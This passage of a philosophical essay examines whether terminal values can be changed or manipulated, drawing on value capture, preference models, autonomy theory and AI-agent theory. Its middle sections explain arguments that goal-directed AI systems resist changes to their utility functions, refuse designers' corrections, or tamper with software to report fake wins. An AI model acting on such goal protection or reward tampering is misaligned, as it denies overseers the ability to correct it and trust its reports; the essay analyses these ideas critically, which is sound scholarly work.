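His main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, students often chose among schools with different missions by reading, visiting and thinking about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions, because a school that dropped in the rankings lost donations and student interest.

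Only some of these people changed their ends. Nguyen himself says that the schools' administrators may have kept their values and responded to bad incentives. He also excludes people who use a measure as a tool and check from time to time whether it still serves their purpose. The link-removal test helps to sort the cases further:

| Case | What the person does when the link is removed | What the measure changed |
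|---|---|---|
| A dean pursues a high rank to keep donors | Stops if donors no longer care about rank | Means |
| An activist wants a well-ranked school for the influence it brings | Ignores rank if it brings no influence | Means |
| A student believes that rank shows how good the teaching is | Looks for a better guide on learning that it doesn't | A belief, and so the means |
| A student wants the top-ranked school whatever the rank measures | Still wants the top-ranked school | An end |

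Nguyen also mentions people who enter a career for joy and come to care only about the money. Their terminal values have changed if they want the money for its own sake, as Mill's miser does.

Terminal and instrumental values are harder to tell apart in what Nguyen calls application capture. An academic still says they care about truth and understanding, but judges each of their articles by its citation count. If they would stop doing this on learning that the most cited papers were no more insightful than the rest, they have only made a mistake about means. If they would keep counting anyway, their stated goal no longer guides their work. But they may instead have come to understand a successful search for truth as one that earns citations, which would leave them no separate standard for judging whether citations are a good guide. Whether their terminal value has changed would then depend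 on whether we go by the words they use or by what would satisfy them.

Forgetting complicates the test too. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. Someone who takes the device off as soon as a friend reminds them of the goal still values health, but someone who keeps chasing steps after the reminder, even though it hurts their knees, may have acquired a new end.

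Nobody has to intend these changes. People often buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, and Nguyen counts such voluntary cases as value capture. But institutions favour measures that are easy to record and compare on a large scale. Someone who adopts such a measure as a value is steered by the institution's need for countable results, a need they may never have thought about.

### Preferences that depend on what a person notices

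Nguyen's explanation for John and Shelley's behaviour is that a clear score swamped quieter considerations. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a formal model in which this could happen without any change in the person's beliefs. Each option has certain properties. At any given time, only some properties move the person, and M is the set of those properties. The person also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties. They like option x at least as much as option y when

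{properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}

For example, suppose an evening at the opera has the property F (being with friends) and a long walk alone has the property S (reaching the step target). Suppose John's fixed ranking, from best to worst, is {F, S}, {S}, {F}, and the empty set.

| Properties that move John | Opera | Walk | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
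| F only | {F} | empty | Opera |
| F and S | {F} | {S} | Walk |

When John puts on the Fitbit, the step target starts to motivate him and he reverses his choice. His ranking hasn't changed, and he hasn't learned anything relevant, since he already knew that people sit down at the opera.

Dietrich and List derive a single fixed ranking from two modest conditions. A person must be indifferent between options that don't differ in the properties the person cares about. And if the person starts to care about a property that neither of two options has, their preference between those two must stay the same. Given a technical assumption about which sets of properties a person can care about, they prove that preferences meet both conditions exactly when those preferences follow from a single fixed ranking.

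Whether John's terminal values have changed depends on how we interpret the model. Dietrich and List mainly treat his preference between the opera and the walk as fundamental, which means a fundamental preference has changed. But they also allow us to treat the ranking as his deepest preference, in which case only his perception of the options has changed. They leave the choice between these interpretations to psychology. Strohmaier and Messerli regard the ranking as a kind of preference and conclude that the model doesn't include truly fundamental change.

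Both interpretations are hard to accept. If the ranking contains John's terminal values, he already preferred reaching a step target to being with friends before he had heard of step targets. If his terminal values are whatever moves him now, they change whenever his attention does. Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to reverse his preference once he is inside. It would be odd to say that entering the bar would change his terminal values.

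In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that players rank outcomes by adding up the payoffs that motivate them. A player motivated only by their own payoff will defect, because defecting gives them 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A player motivated by both payoffs will cooperate, because cooperating gives a total of 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects. The selfish player and the altruistic one rank outcomes by the same rule, but few people would say that they have the same terminal values.

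John might also choose the walk for a different reason. Suppose he ranks friends above steps, but focusing on the score stops him from thinking about his friends. The opera then has no property that moves him, so he goes for the walk. Dietrich and List mention a similar suggestion by the social scientist Richard Titmuss, who compared paid and unpaid blood donation and thought that people who focus too much on money may lose sight of the good they are doing. If this happened to John, reminding him of his friends should lead him to choose the opera again. In the version in the table, he already has his friends in mind, so a reminder would make no difference.

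Dietrich and List argue that learning can't easily explain why people switch back and forth between the same two preferences as their surroundings change, because learning rules possibilities out. This is their reply to anyone who defends fixed ends by saying that a change in attention is really a change in information. If they are right, an advertiser who controls what people notice can reverse their choices without giving them a false belief or altering their ranking, a kind of influence that the choice between "it changes beliefs" and "it changes values" leaves out.

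A model that lets us choose which properties motivate a person could fit almost anything they do. Dietrich and List accept that it makes predictions only when we add further hypotheses. For example, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, they can sort their options into no more than eight levels.

### Why behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants

Other models also have the problem that they can fit almost any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

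They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short: some possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Suppose the number theorist has to choose between mathematics and politics, and chooses politics. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of politics | Value of mathematics | How the person decides | Choice |
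|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest value | Politics |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest value | Politics |
| 0 | 0 | Picks politics whatever the values are | Politics |

The person in the first row is rational and likes politics, while the person in the second row is anti-rational and dislikes politics. Watching more of their choices wouldn't help us tell them apart, because if we reverse the sign of every value and make the person always pick the worst option, their behaviour stays the same in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

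Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the anti-rational one, even if it seems perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation in the third row is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond the behaviour itself. They prove both results for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

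They also argue, without proving it, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex, because it would have to specify how biased people are and in what circumstances. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include details like these and identify which of them are errors, and people from different cultures disagree about what is rational.

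Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which opposite aims lead a rational player to the same choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win money and think she probably will because her cards are so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems so confident.

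We could distinguish these aims by seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, which is a version of the link-removal test. When she knows he has the winning hand, she should fold if she wants the money and call if she wants to flatter him. But this assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. An anti-rational Alice who wanted to flatter Bob would fold, and we would wrongly conclude that she wanted the money. The link-removal test therefore needs an assumption about how people reason, which the test can't supply.

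Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same idea to manipulation. Suppose someone uses propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to make a person pursue a new aim. We could say that the person is still rational and, in their new situation, wants something new. Or we could say that they want what they always wanted, but the manipulator has taken away their ability to pursue it. Both descriptions fit everything the person does before and after the manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann think the second is much more likely, but base this on our intuitions about people. Even a complete record of the number theorist's actions would not show whether a hidden optimiser had changed their terminal values or only overridden them.

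The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to reveal the difference between the two, not that there is no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must share some further assumptions. Evidence from inside the mind could also help. If we could inspect the procedure Alice follows and knew what each part of it represented, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be real mental states that cause choices. If they are right, the number theorist's mind can't work in all three of the ways in the table, even if nobody watching could tell which is correct.

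### Managed and unmanaged goals

A proposal from 2026 would replace the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals with one between unmanaged and managed goals. Suppose someone wants caffeine and sets out to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and tea is available, they should readily drop the goal of getting coffee. That goal is managed, because the process that set it up can limit, revise or end it. An unmanaged goal is free of such control. The difference is a matter of degree, though the proposal suggests that goals tend to cluster towards the two ends.

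This describes many of Allport's and Nguyen's cases well. A step target is a managed goal while the walker regularly checks whether it is improving their health, and it becomes less managed as the checks stop. A hidden optimiser could therefore create a new end by giving someone a useful target and discouraging them from reviewing it.

A goal can be both terminal and closely managed. In Wei Dai's model, the love of mathematics is a terminal value, but it is closely managed because the unconscious part can remove it. This control does not make the value instrumental, because that depends on the person's own reasons for having it. We therefore need both distinctions to describe a hidden optimiser that controls a terminal value.

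The proposal also describes goals as belonging to subagents. An objection from neuroscience is that the brain mostly plans for one goal at a time, so goals may compete for attention without planning against one another. This is a reason to doubt that the mind is full of subagents supervising goals, but terminal and instrumental goals could still differ. A desire for coffee can fade when someone gets caffeine another way, even if no separate part of the mind supervises that desire.

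### Clear cases on either side of a vague line

People who want to keep the original distinction can accept that it is vague. In Yudkowsky's example, the desire to give a sister penicillin would vanish if the speaker came to believe it would kill her. In Allport's, a mother's love for her son has outlasted every reason she once had for looking after him. A distinction that separates these two cases is useful even if it doesn't classify every case in between.

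Many wants are partly terminal and partly instrumental. The citizen's preference for democracy, for example, rests partly on the belief that democracy curbs corruption. Strohmaier and Messerli say we could count this as one preference that would survive the loss of that belief, or as two preferences with the same content. Either way, part of what the citizen wants doesn't depend on anything else they want.

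We can put rough numbers on a mixture of terminal and instrumental value. Suppose a musician practises for ten hours a week and would still practise for seven if nobody would ever hear them. The prospect of an audience accounts for the other three hours. If a year ago the same musician would have practised for only two hours without an audience, their interest in playing now depends much less on being heard. We can ask how much of this change a hidden optimiser caused without identifying the day on which playing became an end in itself.

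A more radical doubt is whether anyone has terminal values at all. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the philosopher Richard Bradley's observation that people wouldn't want wealth or good looks if these made others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on some beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a preference can vary with circumstances without being derived from another preference.

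They add that not every preference can be derived from another. If every one were, the chain would either go on forever, which a finite brain could not store, or form a circle. For example, someone might prefer philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance. That sounds odd as a justification, and people usually just say that they like one thing more.

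The case against circles is weaker than the case against endless chains, because some wants seem to support each other. A person may love choral singing partly for the friends it brings and value those friends partly for the singing. But Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that even if every preference depended on others, some changes in the network would begin with a change in desire and others with a change in belief. We could still ask, then, whether a hidden optimiser can do more than mislead people.

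The vagueness does make a patient manipulator harder to resist. The recruiter's target comes to value the meetings so gradually that they may never notice a point at which the means became an end. By the time the change is obvious, the target cares about the meetings for their own sake and has a new reason to keep attending.

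## Whether a person can guard terminal values against change

Someone who knew that a movement's meals and company would leave them devoted to it might refuse to go to the first meeting. An argument from work on artificial intelligence suggests that anyone who plans ahead has a reason to refuse in such cases. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any system with goals will protect its utility function from modification. The system compares possible futures by the utility function it has now. If that function changed, its later self would pursue something else, and the future would probably be worse by its present standards. In a talk on the same subject, Omohundro imagined an arsonist giving a book lover the goal of burning books.

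The argument is supposed to hold whatever goal the system has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies it to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would try to stop anyone from tampering with that goal.

In the best-known illustration, given in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse. *Preference stability*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives his reasoning: if he takes the pill, he will murder people and more people will be dead, which he now regards as bad. In the expected utility formula, the pill changes the probabilities, because a murderous Gandhi will act differently, but Gandhi still uses his current utility function to decide, so he gives no weight to the satisfaction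 his later self would take in killing.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that the reason to guard goals against change applies only to terminal values. People have good reason to change their instrumental goals when they learn something new. A hidden optimiser should therefore meet more resistance if it openly attacks a person's terminal values than if it offers what looks like a better way to achieve them.

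Even Gandhi's refusal depends on his beliefs. The LessWrong writer erratio asks whether anything could persuade him to take the pill, and describes emergencies in which only a Gandhi willing to kill could prevent a disaster. Suppose he expects 3 murders if he takes the pill and 1,000 deaths if he refuses. By his present values he should take it, because he cares about people's lives and values his pacifism mainly as a way of protecting them. Someone could therefore get him to take it by convincing him of a false emergency.

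### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: what to do in the world, and which utility function to have at the next step. They illustrate it with a chess-playing program that gets rewards for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the highest possible score to everything. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

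- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed utility function will change its behaviour.

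Suppose the program predicts that it will win 6 of its next 10 games. If it used the bug, it would no longer rank any move above another and would win only 1.

| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it uses the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the maximum score by adopting a utility function that gives that score to everything. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing and not changing, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep acting optimally by its original utility function. If a change would lead it to act worse in some situation it might face, a plan with the change would score lower than the same plan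 without it, so the agent would not choose that plan. It can still make harmless changes, such as ones that let it think faster.

Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite gain. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Under it, even the ignorant agent in the table would keep its goal, because it expects to do equally well whether it keeps the goal or changes it.

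Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as judged by their original goals. The theorem is more useful for showing that protecting goals depends on foreseeing the effects of a change and judging them by present values. People do this only some of the time. Someone who turns down political office for fear of coming to enjoy power reasons like the realistic agent. Someone who takes a job without wondering how it will change them is like the ignorant agent, and someone who tries to stop wanting a promotion in order to be happy without it is like the hedonistic agent.

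Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen worldviews includes the cases between realistic and hedonistic. A person is realistic in this sense if they give full weight to their present worldview, hedonistic if they give it none, and in between if they give it partial weight.

The theorem also does not protect beliefs. Everitt and colleagues note that even a realistic chess program might tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

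### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers think the argument fails even for an agent that sees the change coming. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal one has. A LessWrong discussion of the paper tests this with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. In Southan, Ward and Semler's view, she is never irrational about means, because she paints while she has the goal and stops only once she has lost it.

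A critic in the discussion replies that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes a person more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is often rational. He denies only that rationality requires a person to keep it.

The critic seems right about Marian if she wants a blue wall. But people care about satisfying some wants only while they have them. Ronya, another example from the discussion, aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it. If she drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday, it is hard to see what she has lost. Gandhi, by contrast, wants people to live whether or not he will still care about them. If the number theorist wanted to do mathematics only while it interested them, they had no reason to guard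 that interest, and a hidden optimiser could have removed it without resistance.

### Losing a value in small steps

Gandhi finds the murder pill easy to refuse because its effect is so large. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander describes a more tempting offer. Gandhi gets $1 million for each pill he takes, and each reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. He may decide he can safely take five. But the person who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's original reluctance, and is less bothered than the original Gandhi by the prospect of falling to 90%.

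Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he is, but no more. One way to put numbers on this is to say that each Gandhi values taking *n* more pills at

n − n²/10

The first term is the good he could do with the money, in millions of dollars, and the second is how much he dislikes what he would become. The total is highest at five pills, where it is 2.5, and negative beyond ten.

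| Reluctance of the Gandhi who is deciding | Where he plans to stop | His own valuation of the plan | The original Gandhi's valuation of all the pills up to there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 85% | 80% | 2.5 | −20 |
| 5% | 0% | 2.5 | −900 |

Each plan looks as good as the last to the Gandhi who makes it. Each Gandhi judges by his present values, as the goal-protection argument says he should, but Gandhi still ends up with no reluctance to murder.

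Refusing every pill would be worth 0 to the original Gandhi, and stopping at five would be worth 2.5. He can get the 2.5 if he fixes the limit while he still has all his pacifism. Alexander suggests that he swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. With 95% of his pacifism left, Gandhi would still like to take five more pills, but he would gain only 2.5, so he will stop if the possessions are worth more than that to him. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which he uses to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

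With foresight but no fence, Gandhi would keep his pacifism but miss out on the money. Suppose he and all his successors can predict one another's choices, and refuse any pill that brings no overall gain. Working backwards from the last pill, we find that only a Gandhi with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of his pacifism left would stop, because he knows that one more pill would lead to a fall of ten points, which brings him no overall gain. The original Gandhi, at 100%, refuses the first pill for the same reason, since it would lead to 90%.

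Alexander notices the same pattern when he plays computer games at night. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they do again. Here the passing of time changes his preferences, as the pills do in the other case. He recommends seeing the choice at midnight as one between stopping and probably playing all night.

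A fence works only if it relies on something the pills don't change. The threat to his possessions restrains the 95% Gandhi because he still cares about them. A newcomer to the recruiter's movement could promise a friend to leave after three months, whatever they felt by then, but the movement might weaken the friendship first. The newcomer would also need a reason to make the promise. Unlike Gandhi, who knows what each pill does, they may think they are only going out to dinner and not suspect that the meetings could change their values.

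### What protection requires

A person can guard a terminal value only if they know they have it, notice when something is changing it, and can control how that influence reaches them. A hidden optimiser can prevent each of these.

Omohundro expects a system that can modify itself to first work out exactly what its goals are, because otherwise it might alter them by mistake. People find this very difficult, and Bostrom suggests that they often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. He distinguishes between changing one's values and changing one's beliefs about them. The two feel alike, which a manipulator can exploit. For example, a recruiter who tells someone that they have always longed for a cause is inviting them to treat a new value as a discovery about themselves.

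A change is hard to notice when it is slow, as with the recruiter's target, or when it has no visible cause, as in Wei Dai's model. Yudkowsky and colleagues claim only that values should be stable if the agent can correctly predict how a modification will affect it. *Preference stability* adds that less capable agents may not understand which changes to themselves would preserve their preferences.

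An inclination to protect their values leaves a person worse off if they notice a change too late, because they then protect the new values. Suppose Gandhi mistakenly took a pill that made him want to murder people, and a doctor then offered him an antidote. He would refuse it because it would lead to fewer murders. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for designers who give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and then want to correct it. Similarly, if a hidden optimiser changes a person's values without their noticing, they will probably defend the change.

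Controlling the route matters because a person may foresee a change and be unable to stop it. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, not changes that somebody else makes. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects systems to look out for deception and defend themselves against manipulation, since their utility function is the most precious thing they have. People can do something similar, as when the man fighting alcoholism stays out of the bar, but they can't keep away from the unconscious part of their own mind.

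An optimiser with enough power over someone's circumstances may be able to get them to agree to a change in their values. Omohundro points out that a system that became very poor might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might agree to give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the agent consents because, by its present values, refusing would be worse.

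### Whether people are such agents, and whether they should be

People also make mistakes that the theorem excludes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, compared four kinds of imperfect agent. The damage from a wrong model of the world, a wrong rate of discounting the future or slightly wrong values does not increase over time. But if an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, the gap between its goals and the original ones may grow exponentially. For example, if the gap grew by 10% a year, it would be about 17 times as large after thirty years. People sometimes fail to choose the best action, so we can't assume that a general tendency to protect their values would keep those values in place for life.

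People also choose to change their terminal values. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly like children now. They can expect to spend time and money on the child that they would now rather spend on other things. On a simple version of the goal-protection argument, they should hesitate as Gandhi does, but few people would call the decision irrational.

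Bostrom explains such cases by supposing that the person has other terminal values that favour the change. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or want the experience of being a parent, which involves caring about the child. If so, they are still judging the future by their present values. People who try to become more compassionate, or to resolve a conflict between two things they want, may be doing the same.

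A person can sometimes gain by changing a value they want to keep. For example, even by selfish standards, a selfish trustee in the trust game should acquire a visible dislike of betrayal if they can. Bostrom and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) both mention agents that adopt the goal of honouring their agreements for this reason. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a version in which an agent makes itself want revenge whatever the consequences and lets its enemies know. So even a perfect planner would not always keep its terminal values.

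A harder case is a change that improves someone's values by standards they don't yet hold. Yudkowsky and colleagues remark that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. They conclude that values should not stay fixed, although most random changes would make them worse. A slaveholder in 1800 could have guarded his values by refusing to listen to abolitionists, predicting, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, that the change would lead him to do things he opposed. Anyone who wants to stay open to moral argument has to leave some way for their terminal values to change, and a skilled manipulator may be able to use it too.

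The goal-protection argument therefore does not support the view that terminal values stay fixed. Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill only because it would change his values, and a person whose terminal values could not change would not need to protect them. The argument is about what a certain kind of planner would resist if it saw the change coming, but a hidden optimiser works on people who do not see it.

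## Whether manipulation can reach the values a person endorses on reflection

Someone who misses a change in their values as it happens might still catch it afterwards. They could examine what they now want, decide that part of it is not their own, and refuse to act on it. This would be a defence against hidden optimisers if reflection relied on standards that an optimiser couldn't change. Philosophers who write about autonomy often suppose that a powerful enough manipulator could change those standards too, and they disagree about whether the resulting values would be the person's own.

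### Wanting a desire to move you

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that a desire is a person's own when they want it to be the desire that moves them to act. Wanting to have the desire is not enough. One of his examples is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving because he thinks it would help him understand them. He doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so it would not be his own in Frankfurt's sense.

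An addict may take a drug while wishing his desire to abstain would win. Frankfurt thinks he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict may be just as dependent but pleased about it, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. This second addict's craving is his own because he wants it to move him.

If Frankfurt is right, a manipulator who only plants a craving has not changed the person's own values. Suppose an employer could give an employee a craving to work at weekends. If the employee resented it, it would be like the first addict's craving. But if the employer could also make the employee glad to have it, the desire to work would count as the employee's own.

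Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Frankfurt later answered that a person need only be satisfied with a desire, in the sense of having no inclination to change it. This avoids an endless series of desires about desires, but it also makes manipulation easier, because a manipulator would only need to remove the person's inclination to change the desire.

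### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) presents a case designed to test theories like Frankfurt's. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many other things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought about carefully over the years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann but fails to persuade her. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones.

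Beth notices that she has changed. She supposes that her old way of life had gone stale and that she has finally come to appreciate the worth of philosophical work. On reflection, she endorses her new values completely, just as Ann endorses hers.

The number theorist could easily give the same explanation she does. Both care about different things than they used to, are sincere about it, and do not know what caused the change. By Frankfurt's standard, Beth's new values are her own, because she wants them to motivate her and has no inclination to change them. Mele thinks this is clearly wrong. Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitudes towards them, so if Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, the difference must be in how they got them.

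Frankfurt wrote in the 1970s that what causes a person to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether they act freely. In a reply published in 2002, he accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be responsible for acting on it. Mele finds this consequence unacceptable, but Frankfurt argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

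The two sides disagree about whether Beth's new values are her own. Both accept that the dean changes what she wants for its own sake, and neither thinks her powers of reflection would have stopped him. Mele only stipulates that brainwashing can change values in this way. If it can, a person's endorsement of their values on reflection doesn't prove that nobody has manipulated them.

### What a value's history can settle

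Mele's own account depends on how Beth acquired her new values. In his view, she isn't autonomous in having them because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mind, she can't in practice get rid of them, she didn't arrange the process herself, and none of her earlier values support them. If she had hired the brainwashers to cure her of laziness, his verdict could be different.

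John Christman proposed another test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The person must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that prevent reflection. Beth fails this test because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them.

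Ordinary upbringing is a problem for both accounts. A woman whose parents gave her a violin at four and praised her whenever she practised may, at thirty, love music for its own sake and be glad that she does. Her parents shaped her values before she could judge them, and without her consent, yet few people would say that her love of music isn't her own.

Mele can answer that the parents bypassed nothing, because a four-year-old has little ability to assess and control her values. Good parents also leave a child able to give up the violin later. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that the earlier a manipulator starts, the less there is to bypass. Parents who raised a child to be devoted to a cult would then have to be at fault for some reason other than bypassing, such as leaving the child unable to reconsider.

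Christman can't ask whether the four-year-old would have resisted after thinking it over, because she couldn't think it over, but he could ask about the adult. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks whether someone would feel alienated from a value if they reflected, in a variety of conditions, on how they had come to have it. The violinist would not, but her upbringing also shaped the standards she uses to judge it, and the same is true of a person whose parents raised them in the cult. Even Beth might not mind when she learned what the dean had done, and might be grateful for the result.

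The two historical accounts can also disagree. Suppose a whistleblower has the brainwashers secretly restore Beth's old values. Mele can say the restored values are hers because they are supported by what she valued before the dean interfered. But they fail Christman's original test, because the industrious Beth would have resisted the change, just as a Gandhi who had been made murderous would refuse the antidote. Christman could reply that her resistance would be a product of the brainwashing, but then he would need to know which of her values are really hers before he could apply the test.

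### Desires as targets of manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle treats desire, like belief, as one of three levers that a manipulator can move. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and desires should fit what the person believes they have reason to do. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's lever away from the setting that they, the manipulator, consider ideal for that person. Temptation is a typical case, as when the target still thinks they should go home but now wants to stay for another drink.

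Beth is harder to fit into this account because her new desires match her new beliefs about what she has reason to do. In later work, Noggle describes manipulation more simply as getting someone to make a mistake, but it isn't obvious what mistake Beth is making when she enjoys her work. A dean who sincerely thought every philosopher should live like Ann would not be moving Beth away from what he considered ideal. He would still have wronged her, but we might have to call it something other than manipulation.

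The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a form of trickery that does not respect people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition concerns how an influence works, so it covers influences on desires as well as beliefs. It also covers a recruiter who offers a guest real meals and company but hides the plan to make the guest devoted to a movement.

Under either definition, a manipulator can target a desire. An unconscious drive for status does not fit either definition well, because it has no opinion about what is ideal for the person and can't trick anyone unless it is an agent. Whether such a drive can change the values people endorse depends on how the mind works.

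### A reward for imagined approval

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a way manipulation could change the values a person endorses on reflection. He describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), which tries to explain why people are so unlike the goal-protecting planners that many AI theorists expect.

Byrnes starts from the view that the brain learns from innate reward signals. He explains in *Social drives 1* that a reward in this sense is something in the brain. Eating cheese will probably trigger several reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. People have dozens of innate drives and come to want the things that trigger them.

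One of them, in his theory, is a drive he calls Approval Reward. Suppose you are talking to Zoe, whom you admire, and you are paying attention to each other. You get a pleasant signal if she seems pleased and an unpleasant one if she seems displeased. The signal spreads to similar situations, including ones in which Zoe is absent and you imagine what she would think of you. Byrnes estimates that this happens thousands of times a day, usually without the person noticing.

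Byrnes argues that approval affects what people endorse on reflection because thinking about oneself tends to call up how one looks from the outside. Such a thought therefore feels good or bad partly according to what admired people would think. People endorse the desires that feel good in these thoughts, try to strengthen them and regard them as their real selves, while their other desires seem like mere urges.

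For example, someone may like both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire people who love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, the person will probably say that they missed their walk because they are addicted to a silly book. If their friends admire well-read people, the person will probably say that restlessness kept them from reading. The person likes both activities in either case, but endorses the one their friends admire.

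Human reflection works very differently from reflection in a goal-protecting planner, whose attitudes towards its desires follow from what it already wants. Byrnes thinks that in people, the reward system also reacts to the desire itself, as our friends might if they could read our minds.

If this is right, examining one's values is a poor way to find out whether status-seeking has shaped them. A former mathematician who spends time among reformers they admire will start to feel proud of caring about politics. When they later ask themselves what matters to them, their answer will depend largely on what they imagine those reformers would admire. Reflection may even strengthen this influence. Byrnes says that reflection lets people scheme against urges they don't endorse, so a person might give up an unfashionable pleasure because they had thought hard about it.

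The endorsed values would still be terminal. Byrnes says that people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he dislikes the thought of being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet is hardly bothered by disagreeing publicly with someone who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he mainly wants to be honest and correct, although he learned to value both partly through other people's approval. This is only one person's introspection, but it fits the difference between what causes a value and what the value is for.

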